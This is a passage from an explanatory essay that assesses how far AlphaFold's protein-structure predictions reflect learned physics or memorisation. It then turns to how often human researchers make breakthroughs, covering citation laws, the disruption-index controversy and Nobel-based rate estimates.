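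AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the distances around it will match a laboratory measurement. Jumper and colleagues checked the scores on 10,795 protein chains whose structures were too recent for the training data, and found a correlation of 0.76 between confidence and accuracy. They had trained five versions of the network, and for each protein kept the structure with the highest confidence.

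### Training on measurements and on its own predictions

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured protein structures, as of the end of April 2018. DeepMind trained the network both to predict these structures and to fill in hidden entries in the table of related protein sequences, much as some language models learn by filling in missing words.

The main error that AlphaFold's training reduced was the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atoms, although Hassabis describes the objective as minimising free energy. The training rewarded the network for matching the shapes that laboratories had recorded, regardless of why proteins take those shapes.

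DeepMind then used a trained network to predict structures for 355,993 further sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch. Three-quarters of the new network's examples came from these predictions and the rest from the archive. The new network could learn from the predictions because it was given only part of each chain and a sample of the related sequences, so it had to reach the same answer from less evidence. Jumper and colleagues report that this considerably improved its accuracy.

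The procedure resembles AlphaGo's self-play, but with a weaker check on errors. When AlphaGo plays itself, the rules of Go determine who won, so training can correct a bad judgement. If AlphaFold was confident about a wrong structure, nothing corrected it, and the next round of training used that structure as if it had been measured in a laboratory. Only the measured structures were known to be right.

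### The scores at CASP

The main score at CASP, the biennial contest in structure prediction, is called GDT_TS. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as an average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström of its measured position, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If 60 per cent of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80 per cent within 2, 95 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores about 84 out of 100.

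CASP ranks teams by adding up their z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a team is above the average for each protein. DeepMind first entered in 2018 with an earlier, quite different version of AlphaFold. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that it totalled 52.8 on the proteins with no detectable relative of known structure, against 36.6 for the next team. For 2020, *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives totals of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for David Baker's group, which came second. The totals from the two years are not comparable, because they depend on the number of proteins and on how well the other teams did.

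Jumper and colleagues report error as a distance, which is easier to interpret than a score. They give the median error in the position of the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each structure. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares teams by TM-score, which measures the similarity of two overall shapes from 0 to 1. Two structures that score above 0.5 usually have the same general fold.

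| CASP result in 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Total z-score | 244.0 | 92.1 |
| Median backbone error | 0.96 ångströms | 2.8 ångströms |
| Average TM-score, all 87 targets | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Average TM-score, 23 hardest targets | 0.84 | 0.61 |

AlphaFold 2's typical error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom. Its median GDT_TS score was 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* puts in the range of experimental structures. Teams competed under code numbers. When the assessors met in August 2020, one of them, Nick Grishin, said group 427 was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". A laboratory at the meeting responded by entering an extra protein, a receptor from the membrane of a single-celled organism, for which it had its own X-ray data. Group 427, which turned out to be AlphaFold 2, scored around 80 on it, and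 the next best groups scored around 55.

The accuracy also held up outside the contest. On 3,144 newer chains without a close relative in the training data, Jumper and colleagues found a median error of 1.46 ångströms. A program that could only look up proteins in its training data would not have been this accurate.

### More than 260 million structures

By September 2026 the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* held more than 260 million predicted structures, which anyone can download and use for free. The database is a joint project of Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European public institute for biological data. Decades of laboratory work had produced structures covering 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). Biologists also use the predictions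 when they make new measurements, because a good guess at a protein's shape helps them interpret X-ray and microscope data.

Most of the predicted structures are variations on shapes that biologists already knew, but some are not. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues used AlphaFold to predict how viral proteins pair up. They sorted about 8,000 high-confidence predictions into 1,598 groups by how the two proteins' surfaces fit together. In 471 groups, the fit did not detectably resemble any that a laboratory had measured. These groups are good candidates for new kinds of fit, but they are still predictions that need to be checked.

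AlphaFold made discoveries in the way that a survey of an unmapped coast does. It gave people a great many new facts, most of them reliable enough to act on. Nobody thinks less of a map because it doesn't explain the coast's shape, but people do not usually rank a map with a theory such as plate tectonics, which explains why coasts are where they are.

### A shape without an explanation

When DeepMind announced the CASP result, the contest's co-founder John Moult described the fifty-year-old problem as "how do proteins fold up?" (quoted in Muoio, *DeepMind AI's protein folding prediction achieves unprecedented accuracy*). The question can mean what shape a protein ends up in, which AlphaFold 2 can usually predict. It can also mean how a loose chain gets there, which AlphaFold 2 was not built to answer. That would require explaining which forces pull the chain into place, in what order, and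 how it finds one shape among an astronomical number of possible ones.

The structures inside the network are steps in a calculation, though they can look like an explanation of how proteins fold. Jumper and colleagues extracted a draft structure after every block and found that a difficult protein from the COVID-19 virus kept rearranging almost to the end, while an easier protein settled within a few blocks. But the calculation starts with the protein in separate pieces, all at a single point, and a real protein does not start that way.

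*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that AlphaFold 2 does not derive structures from a compact theory of folding. A model can make good predictions without such a theory. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes an example in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but the researchers found no sign that the models had learned Newtonian mechanics.

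AlphaFold might still have learned some physics that nobody has managed to write down. If so, researchers could perhaps extract it, and the predictions should hold for proteins unlike any in the archive. If the network mostly relies on familiar patterns, its predictions will be least reliable for those unfamiliar proteins, where a discovery would be most interesting. Several groups have tried to find out which is true.

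### The case for a learned energy function

In theory, a protein's sequence is enough to determine its shape, because the chain settles into an arrangement with low free energy. A program that could calculate the energy of any arrangement could search for the lowest without using the sequences of related proteins. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) propose that AlphaFold has learned something similar, a score that measures how well a shape suits a sequence and is best near the true structure. They call this score an "energy", though it is not the physical quantity. In their account, AlphaFold needs the related sequences only to find the right region to search.

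They tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys (candidate structures of varying accuracy). They gave AlphaFold the protein's sequence and one decoy as a template, but no related sequences. They blanked out the decoy's own sequence and removed most of its side chains (the parts that differ between amino acids) so that AlphaFold could not simply match the two sequences. They then ranked the decoys by the product of two of AlphaFold's confidence scores and a measure of how closely its output matched the decoy.

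AlphaFold's ranking had an average correlation of 0.925 with the decoys' true quality, where 1 would be perfect. DeepAccNet, a program trained specially for the task, reached 0.831, and Rosetta's hand-designed energy function reached 0.760. When AlphaFold had no relatives or template to work from, it predicted the structures of these proteins poorly, with an average TM-score of 0.408, so it could recognise good structures that it could not find. Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test with structures from the 2020 contest, which were newer than AlphaFold's training data, and AlphaFold beat every method that had entered.

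This is strong evidence that the network can evaluate a protein's shape without evolutionarily related sequences. It is weaker evidence that the network has learned physics, because it might instead evaluate a shape by its resemblance to the shapes of similar sequences in its training data. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need cases where physics and resemblance to the training data would favor different shapes.

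### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, for example when they bind to another molecule. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4 to 5 per cent of proteins do this. Both folds must have low energy, so a program that had learned how a protein's energy depends on its shape should be able to find both.

*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of AlphaFold 2, as well as AlphaFold 3, on 92 of these proteins. The models generated more than 280,000 structures and produced both folds for 32 proteins, or 35 per cent. Both folds of all 92 had probably been in AlphaFold 2's training data. For seven proteins whose second fold was not in that data, about 280,000 more structures produced only one success.

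One success in seven doesn't show much by itself, because even if the true rate were still 35 per cent, we would expect one success or none nearly a quarter of the time. A retrained network provides better evidence. As Lee and Porter recount, Bryant and Noé trained AlphaFold 2's design again, leaving the alternative shapes of proteins out of the training data. Their network, CFold, still predicted 57 per cent of the missing shapes, most of which involved small or moderate changes, but it consistently failed on proteins that switch folds.

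Wayment-Steele and colleagues think AlphaFold 2 predicts second folds using correlated mutations. When they grouped the sequences of a protein's relatives into small clusters, AlphaFold 2 predicted the second fold from a few of them. It succeeded less often when they shuffled the alignment columns to destroy the correlations. Lee and Porter, who took part in the earlier research on memorisation, replied by giving twelve of the clusters to CFold. None of the 1,200 structures it predicted matched an experimental one. If the correlations had been enough, CFold should have been able to use them, so AlphaFold 2 had probably relied on having those folds in its training data.

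However, the test is a slightly unfair measure of how well AlphaFold judges energy, because DeepMind trained it to produce the structure most likely to appear in the archive. A program could learn why a protein takes its usual fold without finding the rarer one. The confidence scores are harder to excuse. With one method that samples many shapes, 30 per cent of the structures matched neither real fold, but the proportion rose to nearly 70 per cent among the top-ranked structures.

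### Binding sites that could not work

The successors of AlphaFold 2 also predict where small molecules such as drugs attach to a protein. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models by disrupting the pocket where the molecule should fit. Their main example was the enzyme CDK2, which binds ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. Masters and colleagues replaced all eleven amino acids that touch the ATP, first with glycine, the smallest amino acid, then with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket, and then with amino acids of contrasting size and polarity.

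With glycine, all four models left the ATP in much the same position. With phenylalanine, two of the models still put it entirely inside the pocket, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues also ran physics simulations, in which ATP was bound 61 per cent of the time in the original enzyme, 42 per cent of the time in the glycine version, and never in the other two. The glycine predictions were therefore defensible, but the models should not have placed ATP in the other two pockets.

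Masters and colleagues then made the same changes to 285 other pairs of proteins and small molecules, using AlphaFold 3 alone. In more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly, it left the molecule in place whichever change they made. They also replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. Once the molecule had three of these groups, AlphaFold 3 and one other model moved it partly out of the pocket, so they were at least somewhat sensitive to charge.

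The models probably made this mistake because most of their input still described an enzyme with a working pocket. Changing eleven amino acids hardly affects a search for relatives, so the models received almost the same table and the same templates as before. Recall of a particular example cannot fully explain the mistake, because three of the four models also made it with a second enzyme that was not in their training data.

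Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) went much further in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. They took 200 proteins too recent to be in AlphaFold 3's training data and replaced up to 70 per cent of the amino acids, choosing substitutes that should do the most damage. With 40 per cent replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same general fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so their real shapes are unknown, but it seems unlikely that most of them would have folded as before.

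ESMFold, which reads one sequence and does not use a table of relatives, changed its predictions much sooner. This fits the idea that the relatives keep AlphaFold's prediction from changing, although Feldman and colleagues think the training data, which contains almost no damaged proteins, may also be responsible. AlphaFold 3's predictions were just as slow to change for proteins with no similar sequence in its training data as for the others. This is evidence against the idea that it relied on memorized sequences, but it may still have relied on memorized general folds, which very different sequences can share.

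### Looking inside the networks

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) changed the signals inside three such networks, including OpenFold, a faithful copy of AlphaFold 2, to see how the predicted shapes would change. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished positively from negatively charged amino acids. In proteins with two neighbouring helices, they shifted this pattern towards positive on one helix and negative on the other, without changing the sequence. In some cases the predicted helices became a hairpin, two strands lying side by side, which opposite charges help to hold together in real proteins. In ESMFold, shifting the pattern towards the same charge on both strands of an existing hairpin moved the predicted strands about 10 ångströms further apart.

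The effects were strongest early in the network. Later, the table of pairs acted more like a map of distances. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ESMFold, where 91 per cent of the interpretable content of that table was geometrical. So these networks do represent some chemistry and use it to predict a shape.

In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) gradually weakened and blurred the network's learned numbers. The predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein, unfolded in the order that folding experiments had established. Random noise of the same strength produced only broken chains. The result is striking because nobody trained AlphaFold on how proteins unfold, but it concerns one protein, and the effect appeared only when Mehta limited the number of related protein sequences.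 In KaiB, a protein that switches folds, the missing fold did not appear in any of the five networks.

The experiments on the network's internals are compatible with the failures. Lu and colleagues changed the charge signal directly, and the predicted shape changed. Masters and colleagues changed the sequence but left in place the table of related proteins, which still pointed to the old shape. A network can contain sensible rules about charge and still give them little weight when familiar evidence conflicts with them. *PairSAE* (2026) treats how much physics these models capture as an open question, but the evidence is already against the two extreme answers, that AlphaFold is a lookup table or that it applies the laws of physics wherever they hold.

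### AlphaFold beside move 37

Move 37 surprised Go professionals because they had strong expectations about where a stone should go. Biologists have no comparable expectations about most proteins. They cannot picture the folded chain in detail from several hundred letters of sequence, so a predicted structure rarely contradicts what they expected. In 2020, people were surprised instead by the method's accuracy, which DeepMind (2020) said had come decades before many in the field would have predicted.

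AlphaFold is also less well equipped than AlphaGo to identify a surprising answer that is right. AlphaGo's value network was trained on game results, so its evaluation could outweigh move 37's low prior. AlphaFold's confidence score is less independent of the patterns in its training data. Feldman and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 tended to be more confident about single-chain proteins when the training data contained a structure of similar shape. The correlation was a modest 0.39, and new folds can still score well, but a biologist who looks only at the most confident predictions will tend to see familiar shapes. For proteins that switch folds, the score was often higher for a wrong structure than for a right one.

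AlphaFold gives much stronger evidence of reliability than any single move can, and for most scientific purposes reliability matters more than surprise. AlphaFold 2 was tested on 87 cases at CASP and thousands afterwards, and biologists can use the results to estimate how far to trust its next prediction.

Much of the ingenuity went into designing the network. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits decades of structural biology and statistical methods, to which Hassabis and Jumper's team added innovative neural networks. When Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the network one at a time, they found that many different mechanisms contributed to its accuracy, some of them surprising. Researchers already knew that a protein is an unbroken chain, but the team got better results by letting the program ignore this while it worked. That human decision resembles move 37 more closely than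 any of the predicted structures does. It helps explain why praise for AlphaFold so often turns into praise for its designers, though it does not settle Goldberg's objection about where to draw the line between AlphaFold and language models.

### Designing proteins that nature never made

DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team by August 2026. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely accomplished its task and that outside researchers were already continuing the work. One of their systems, ESMFold, predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins known only from DNA in samples of soil, seawater and the like. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that its successor, ESMFold2, has enlarged the known set of proteins again.

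Others are designing new proteins, the field for which Baker received his half of the Nobel Prize. A designer starts with a desired shape or function and looks for a sequence that will produce it. Many sequences may work, including some that never evolved. The structures AlphaFold predicts already existed in organisms, whereas a designed protein may be new. In that respect design is closer to move 37, which nobody had played in that position before.

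Protein design also involves search, which AlphaFold's predictions lack. Roney and Ovchinnikov ran AlphaFold in reverse, adjusting a sequence step by step until the network predicted that it would fold into a chosen shape. On average, 29.1 per cent of the amino acids in their sequences matched those of the natural protein, about as many as with older energy-based methods. This is an odd measure of success, since a completely different sequence might fold just as well, but it can be calculated without a laboratory. Newer tools such as BindCraft use structure predictors in a similar way, with AlphaFold evaluating candidate sequences as AlphaGo's value network evaluated board positions.

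AlphaFold is less dependable for scoring new protein designs. If a predicted structure hardly changes when the sequence does, as Feldman and colleagues found, the score gives the search little guidance, and the search may settle on a sequence that scores well but is a poor design. They cite recent evidence that designs with high confidence scores fail fairly often in the laboratory. A Go program can find out who won by playing the game to the end, but a protein designer has to make the protein and test it to find out whether the design works.

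Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, announced in May that its models had designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, and that these worked in laboratory experiments, binding as tightly as a medicine would need to. The models include ESMFold2 and a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub hypothesises that training on the sequences of all life makes a model learn the rules by which proteins fold and interact. A working binder is good evidence that a model has learned something useful about those rules, but it doesn't show biologists what the rules are.

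## How often people make breakthroughs

People who think AlphaGo and AlphaFold fall short often compare them with Einstein or Kekulé, a standard that hardly any scientist would meet. Judging how demanding that standard is requires a base rate, which for breakthroughs is usually the number per researcher per year. Both breakthroughs and researcher-years are hard to count, and the rate can vary by a factor of more than 100,000 depending on how a breakthrough is defined.

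### What counts as one breakthrough

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used three competing claims to the discovery of oxygen to show how hard it is to count discoveries. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, prepared the gas first but published late. Joseph Priestley collected it in England in 1774 and at first took it for a gas he already knew. Antoine Lavoisier, in Paris, had worked out by 1777 that it was a distinct gas and one of the main parts of air. A historian could count this as one discovery or three, and could date it to almost any year of the 1770s.

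Breakthrough rates can be measured per researcher, per paper or per serious attempt at a hard problem, and choosing between these is also difficult. Most researchers never attempt anything that would count as a breakthrough, so a rate per researcher understates the chances of those who do. But nobody records attempts, so in practice people measure the rate per researcher or per paper.

Kuhn's theory is about the rarest kind of breakthrough, the paradigm shift. Scientists in a field usually share a paradigm, a set of concepts and standards that settles which problems are worth working on and what counts as a solution. Kuhn called research within a paradigm "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles. Sometimes researchers get results that don't fit the paradigm. They can set a few of these anomalies aside, but if the anomalies accumulate, people begin to doubt the field's basic concepts.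 This crisis may end with a new paradigm that replaces the old one in whole or in part.

*Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from early twentieth-century chemistry. Chemists had identified elements by their atomic weight. Then researchers studying radioactivity found substances that differed in weight but that no chemical method could separate. Chemists now define an element by its atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus, and call atoms of one element with different weights isotopes. The new definition changed what counted as the same substance, so chemists could not have reached it just by measuring weights more accurately.

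AlphaFold 2's predictions were normal science by Kuhn's standard, because biologists had already agreed on the puzzle and on how to check a solution. Nearly everything else scientists do is also normal science. But Kuhn thought some revolutions were smaller than Einstein's. In a 1969 postscript, he wrote that a revolution might not look like one to anybody outside a community of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people. If revolutions that small count, paradigm shifts could happen every year without most scientists hearing of them.

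### Many papers and few hits

In 1926 Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, counted the papers of chemists whose surnames began with A or B in a large index of publications. He found a simple pattern:

authors with n papers ≈ authors with one paper / n²

For every 100 chemists with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. About 60 per cent of authors had published only once. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price proposed a more extreme rule, that half of the papers in a field come from a number of people equal to the square root of its total number of authors. In a field of 10,000 authors, 100 people would write half of the papers. Price's rule exaggerates the concentration in many fields, but output is very uneven by any measure.

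Most papers are not breakthroughs, so the next step is to ask how hits relate to output. Dean Simonton, whose formula for creativity gave move 37 a high score, proposed the equal-odds rule:

H = ρ × T

If a constant fraction ρ of a person's works succeed, someone who produces T works can expect H = ρT successes. With ρ at 0.02, a scientist with 50 papers can expect one success and a scientist with 200 can expect four. On this account, famous scientists have more breakthroughs mainly because they produce more work, and practice does not make each new paper more likely to succeed.

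In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues put the papers of 2,887 physicists with long careers in order of publication. They then found the paper by each physicist that gained the most citations within ten years of being published. It was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence. Physicists have their biggest success early in their careers more often than late, but Sinatra and colleagues attribute this to physicists publishing more papers then.

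A purely random process also fails to explain differences between scientists. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed the Q-model, in which a paper's impact is Q × p. Each scientist has a fixed Q, and p is luck, drawn afresh for every paper from the same distribution for everyone. A scientist with twice a colleague's Q will on average get twice as many citations per paper, but the colleague may still have the bigger hit. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the model also fitted careers in the arts better than a model based on chance alone. Stanley Kubrick's highest-impact film came 30 years into his career, while Michael Jackson had his biggest hit much earlier in his. If Q varies this way, the equal-odds rule describes one person's career better than differences between people.

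Breakthroughs are not always randomly timed. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) confirmed that any single hit can come at any point in a career, but found that a person's two or three biggest hits tend to come close together. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the timing is not random in the years around tenure, when an American academic's post becomes permanent. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that Nobel laureates' prizewinning work tends to come early, while the rest of their papers follow the usual pattern. The selection process may explain part of this. Committees often wait decades and only consider living candidates, so a discovery made at 30 is more likely to win than an equally good one made at 65.

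All these studies except the one of prizewinning work measure success mostly by citations, which are a poor guide to breakthroughs. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) reports an estimate, based on how misprints spread between papers, that scientists copy about 80 per cent of their citations from other papers' reference lists. If so, a paper that happens to gain a few early citations will gain more as people copy them, whatever its merits. Citations can still show that luck and output matter, but not how many of the hits deserved their success.

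### Scoring papers by what they displace

The disruption index also uses citations, but it is meant to separate papers that change a field's direction from papers that are merely popular. As *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) recounts, Funk and Owen-Smith devised it for patents, and Wu, Wang and Evans then applied it to scientific papers. The idea is that after a real break with the past, researchers cite the new paper and stop citing the work it was based on. The formula is:

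D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F, B and R count papers published within a fixed period after the paper being measured, often five years. F counts those that cite the paper but none of its references, B those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R those that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The result runs from −1, for work that only strengthens what came before, to +1, for work that completely replaces it.

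Suppose six later papers cite a paper but none of its references, two cite both, and twelve cite only the references. Then D = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 12) = 0.2. The paper has drawn some attention away from its predecessors, but most of the later papers still cite them.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made the index famous in 2023 with a paper in *Nature*. They gave two heavily cited papers as examples. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62, while a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham on calculating the behaviour of electrons scored −0.22. Kohn won a Nobel Prize for that line of work, so a breakthrough can improve on earlier work without being disruptive, even when the index works as intended.

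Park and colleagues scored about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents for disruptiveness. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) summarises the result as a fall of around 90 per cent in average disruptiveness between 1945 and 2010. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* reports that Park and colleagues also found that the number of breakthroughs had stayed constant since the Second World War, while science grew enormously. If both findings are right, science as a whole makes breakthroughs about as often as it used to, but the average researcher makes far fewer. Journalists and politicians took the fall in average disruptiveness to mean that science was running out of ideas.

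### The missing references

A paper with no references gets the maximum score of 1 after a single citation. B and R count papers that cite its references, so both are zero and D becomes F / F. If a database lost the reference list of the paper in the example above, that paper's score would rise from 0.2 to 1.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that this had happened on a large scale. A fault in the plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1 from two of the 2023 paper's charts, although the analysis still included them. Excluding them from the analysis almost eliminated the decline for papers and reduced the decline for patents.

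Holst and colleagues then checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Missing references are more common in older records, so old papers looked more revolutionary than they were. Holst and colleagues also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper made and received, and the average score still declined. Random citations don't depend on the quality of ideas, so this suggests that the method produces a decline by itself.

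Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) dispute this in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They point out that Holst and colleagues took their papers from a different database, SciSciNet, which has about three times as many works without references. A fifth of the works they could match to a more detailed database were not research. They found 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and similar items, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Nobody would expect these to cite earlier research. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database used in the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references correctly recorded there.

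This answers the hand check well, but the problem remains in Web of Science, where 4.3 per cent of papers have the maximum score. Those papers add about 0.043 to the average score, which Park and colleagues put at 0.040. If the two figures cover the same papers, the other 95.7 per cent average slightly below zero, and any trend in the average depends heavily on how one treats the papers with the maximum score.

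Park and colleagues also reran the analysis with an adjustment for papers without references, as their critics had proposed, and still found a decline of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They describe this as equal to the difference between an average paper and a Nobel winner's, which is 0.091 on their figures. The decline is statistically significant, but with more than 22 million papers even a trivial one would be. A better comparison is with the original decline in the physical sciences, where the average fell from 0.36 to 0, more than four times as large a drop. This comparison is rough, because the adjustments also cover other changes in citation habits. Still, each side can claim to be right because most of the original decline was probably an artefact, but some of it remains after the adjustments.

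*Nature* published the criticism and the reply together on 12 August 2026, three years after the original paper. By then Holst and colleagues had softened their title to say that such artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, Holst's university in Brussels, quotes project leader Vincent Ginis as saying that almost the entire decline disappears, but that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, replies that more than 100 independent studies have found a decline.

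That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the studies apply versions of the same index to overlapping records. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists the studies. One of them, covering 463,000 physics papers, used a measure designed to resist changes in the number of references and found a decline from about the 1960s. Studies like this one, and the few that use no citations at all, are stronger evidence than repetitions of the original method.

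Longer reference lists can also lower disruption scores. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that the bottom of the fraction can grow without limit while the top cannot. Suppose the paper in the example above had cited one more work, a classic that 500 other later papers also cite. R would rise from 12 to 512 and D would fall from 0.2 to less than 0.01, though the paper's ideas would be the same. Authors now cite more works than they used to, so scores should drift towards zero even if papers are no less disruptive. According to The Economist, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Huang and Xie have proposed an index meant to avoid the bias, but Lin, Yang and Wu reply that it is biased in the opposite direction.

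It is also unclear whether the index identifies the papers that scientists themselves consider revolutionary. Bornmann and colleagues report that Nobel-winning papers score highly in some studies but no higher than the median comparison paper in others. They plan to run their own test by asking more than 18,000 immunologists to name a revolutionary discovery in their field and then looking up its score. They expect about 500 replies, a response rate of under 3 per cent. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object to using the index to argue for the mandatory retirement of older academics. That argument relies on a decline in disruption with academic age. *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging*, a study of 206,130 long careers, complicates the argument because it finds that older scientists' disruptive work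 is less likely to be displaced by later work.

Funk himself calls citations "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure" (quoted in Curry 2026, *Meta Morsels 3*). The index may eventually show whether the share of disruptive papers is falling, but it cannot give the base rate of breakthroughs because nobody has established what score a breakthrough should have.

### Research productivity

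Economists reach a similar conclusion about decline without using citations. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers it takes to sustain it:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. For decades, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the 2010s, this took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. They estimate that research productivity across the whole American economy has halved every 13 years since the 1930s.

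Measuring progress as a growth rate strongly affects the result. An increase from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 and one from a million to two million both count as one doubling, but the second adds a thousand times as many transistors. Researchers who added the same number of transistors every year would appear to be getting worse. A growth rate is reasonable for economists, who want to know what sustains rising incomes, but it is a poor measure of how many good ideas people have. Most of the growth comes from many small improvements that nobody would call breakthroughs.

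*What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) describes the puzzle this evidence creates. In a model that won Paul Romer a Nobel Prize in 2018, economic growth is proportional to the number of researchers, but America has many more researchers than in the 1950s and its productivity grows more slowly. Many economists think discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates, while the White House's science office blames universities and funding agencies. If the economists are right, it is unfair to compare today's scientists with those of 1900, who had easier problems left to solve.

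### A rough estimate

UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018. The number has grown since, so ten million is a convenient round figure. The Nobel committees for physics, chemistry and medicine recognise about three discoveries a year in total. That is about one discovery for every 3.3 million years of full-time research, or one for every 83,000 careers if a career lasts 40 years.

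This estimate needs several corrections. The prizes usually honour work from decades ago, when there were fewer researchers. With five million researchers, the figure would be one prize per 1.7 million researcher-years. Many of today's researchers are engineers or social scientists, who are very unlikely to win these prizes. And because each committee can give only one prize a year, it has to pass over discoveries that would have won in a weaker year.

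The Nobel Prizes also can't be used to measure a decline in breakthroughs. The committees gave about three science prizes a year when the world had perhaps tens of thousands of scientists, and they give three now, so the number of prizes per researcher has to fall as the profession grows, whatever happens to the quality of its work.

Other definitions give very different rates. The table assumes ten million researchers and careers of 40 years throughout.

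| Definition of the event | Events a year | Researcher-years per event | Careers per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large paradigm shift, assuming ten a century | 0.1 | 100 million | 2.5 million |
| A discovery that wins a science Nobel | 3 | 3.3 million | 83,000 |
| A place on *Science* magazine's annual list of ten breakthroughs | 10 | 1 million | 25,000 |
| A paper in the most cited 1 per cent, assuming 3 million papers a year | 30,000 | 333 | 8 |

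The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 300,000. The bottom row includes more papers than experts would call breakthroughs, since many highly cited papers describe useful methods or review other people's work. The top row depends on a guess about how many revolutions count as large. The two middle rows are closer to what people usually mean by a breakthrough, and give a rate of roughly one per million years of research.

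Averages of this kind also hide large differences between groups. Scientists at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge have shared in about a dozen Nobel Prizes since it opened in 1962. If it has had 400 researchers on average, that is one prize for about every 2,100 researcher-years, some 1,500 times the world rate. The difference is too large to be luck alone, even allowing for the fact that the laboratory was picked for its success. It chose able people, gave them time and good equipment, and worked in a field where major discoveries were within reach.

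### Discoveries made more than once

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases under the title *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. They thought that once a culture has the necessary knowledge, someone will make the discovery, and that who makes it matters less than people suppose.

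In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery, in which several people independently discover the same thing, is the normal pattern, and that discoveries credited to one person often only look like exceptions. Scientists who learn that somebody has beaten them usually abandon the work, so nobody hears that they were about to succeed. As evidence, Merton noted that scientists date their notes and hurry to publish because they expect rivals to make the same discovery soon.

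Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries in detail. Price noticed that the pattern was what one would expect from chance. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up for one at random. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent chance events, predicts how many people will reach for each apple:

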